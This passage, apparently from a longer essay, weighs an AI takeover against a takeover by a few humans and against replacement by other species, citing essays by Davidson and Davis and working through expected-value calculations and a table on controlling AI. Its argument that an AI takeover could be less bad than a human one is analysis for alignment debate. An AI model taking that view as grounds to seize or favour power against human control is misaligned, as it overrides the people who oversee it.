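Davidson thinks the evidence against the AI is weaker than this. A takeover would show that training had failed to make the AI respect human control, but training might still have given it good long-term aims. People who seize power tend to be ruthless and self-obsessed, and some are sadistic. Rulers who were secure and had everything they wanted might behave better, since they would have less reason to harm anyone. But they could still make disastrous mistakes that a highly capable AI would avoid.

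In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad, though Forethought presents the essay as a rough research note. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, one commenter recalled that researchers in earlier conversations had usually reached the opposite conclusion after considering much the same reasons.

Even if Davidson is right, an AI takeover could be much worse than a future in which many people share power. Suppose shared human control is worth 100, a takeover by a few people 20 and an AI takeover 30. If a tenth of the futures under human control end in a takeover by a few people, the expected value of human survival (H) is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 92, more than three times the value of an AI takeover. Davidson's comparison favours AI replacement over human survival only for someone who expects most human futures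 to end in a takeover by a few people.

### Closeness and competence

Any species that replaced humanity might lose control of its own AI, though Brauner and Grosse-Holz's well-coordinated ants might be less likely than humans to do so. If so, the ants would be more likely than humans to act on their own values, but those values would be further from ours.

*The Evolution of Humans Was Net-Negative for Human Values* (Davis, 2024) takes this idea further. Davis published it on LessWrong on 1 April and noted that the date was significant, so it is at least partly a joke. Davis argues that humans are about the least intelligent creatures that could have built a technological civilisation, since a less intelligent species would otherwise have done it first. Our hands also gave us an advantage. Crows have no hands, and octopuses live where they can't light fires, so their descendants might need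 to become cleverer than us before they could develop technology, and might then be better at aligning AI.

Davis concludes that we should value another species' civilisation above our own if its greater chance of aligning AI outweighs the difference in values. That conclusion is sound, but greater intelligence might not improve the odds of aligning AI, since a cleverer species could also build dangerous AI sooner. The odds depend on how good the species is at controlling AI relative to building it.

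Suppose a future under human control is worth 100, and humans have a 40% chance of keeping control of their AI. A future under the ants' control is worth 60 by our standards, but the ants have a 90% chance of keeping control of theirs. A future under an uncontrolled AI is worth 5, whoever builds it. If humans survive for now, the expected value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 5 = 43. If the ants had the same resources, it would be 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 5 = 54.5. The expected value is higher with the ants as long as their chance of keeping control is above about 69%.

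Human extinction could still make matters worse, because the ants might never evolve or might arrive late. It raises the expected value only if p·s for the ants is above 43/54.5, or about 0.79. This threshold depends heavily on how good or bad an uncontrolled AI would be:

| Value of an uncontrolled AI's future | Expected value if humans survive for now | Expected value if ants have the same resources | p·s above which extinction scores higher |
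|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 10 | 49 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 43 | 54.5 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 70 | 59 | None |

Competence at controlling AI matters most if an uncontrolled AI would be terrible. If the AI's future would be about half as good as a human one, losing control does less harm, and humans score higher because their values are closer to the right aims. Closeness also matters more than competence if value falls steeply with distance from those aims. If the ants' future is worth 10 instead of 60, they score lower than humans in the last two rows even if they are certain to control their AI.

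The two qualities may also be hard to combine. Ants cooperate well partly because colony members are close relatives, which gives them little reason to care about outsiders. A civilisation that inherited this kind of cooperation might be excellent at controlling its AI, and then use that AI to build a universe in which only the colony mattered.
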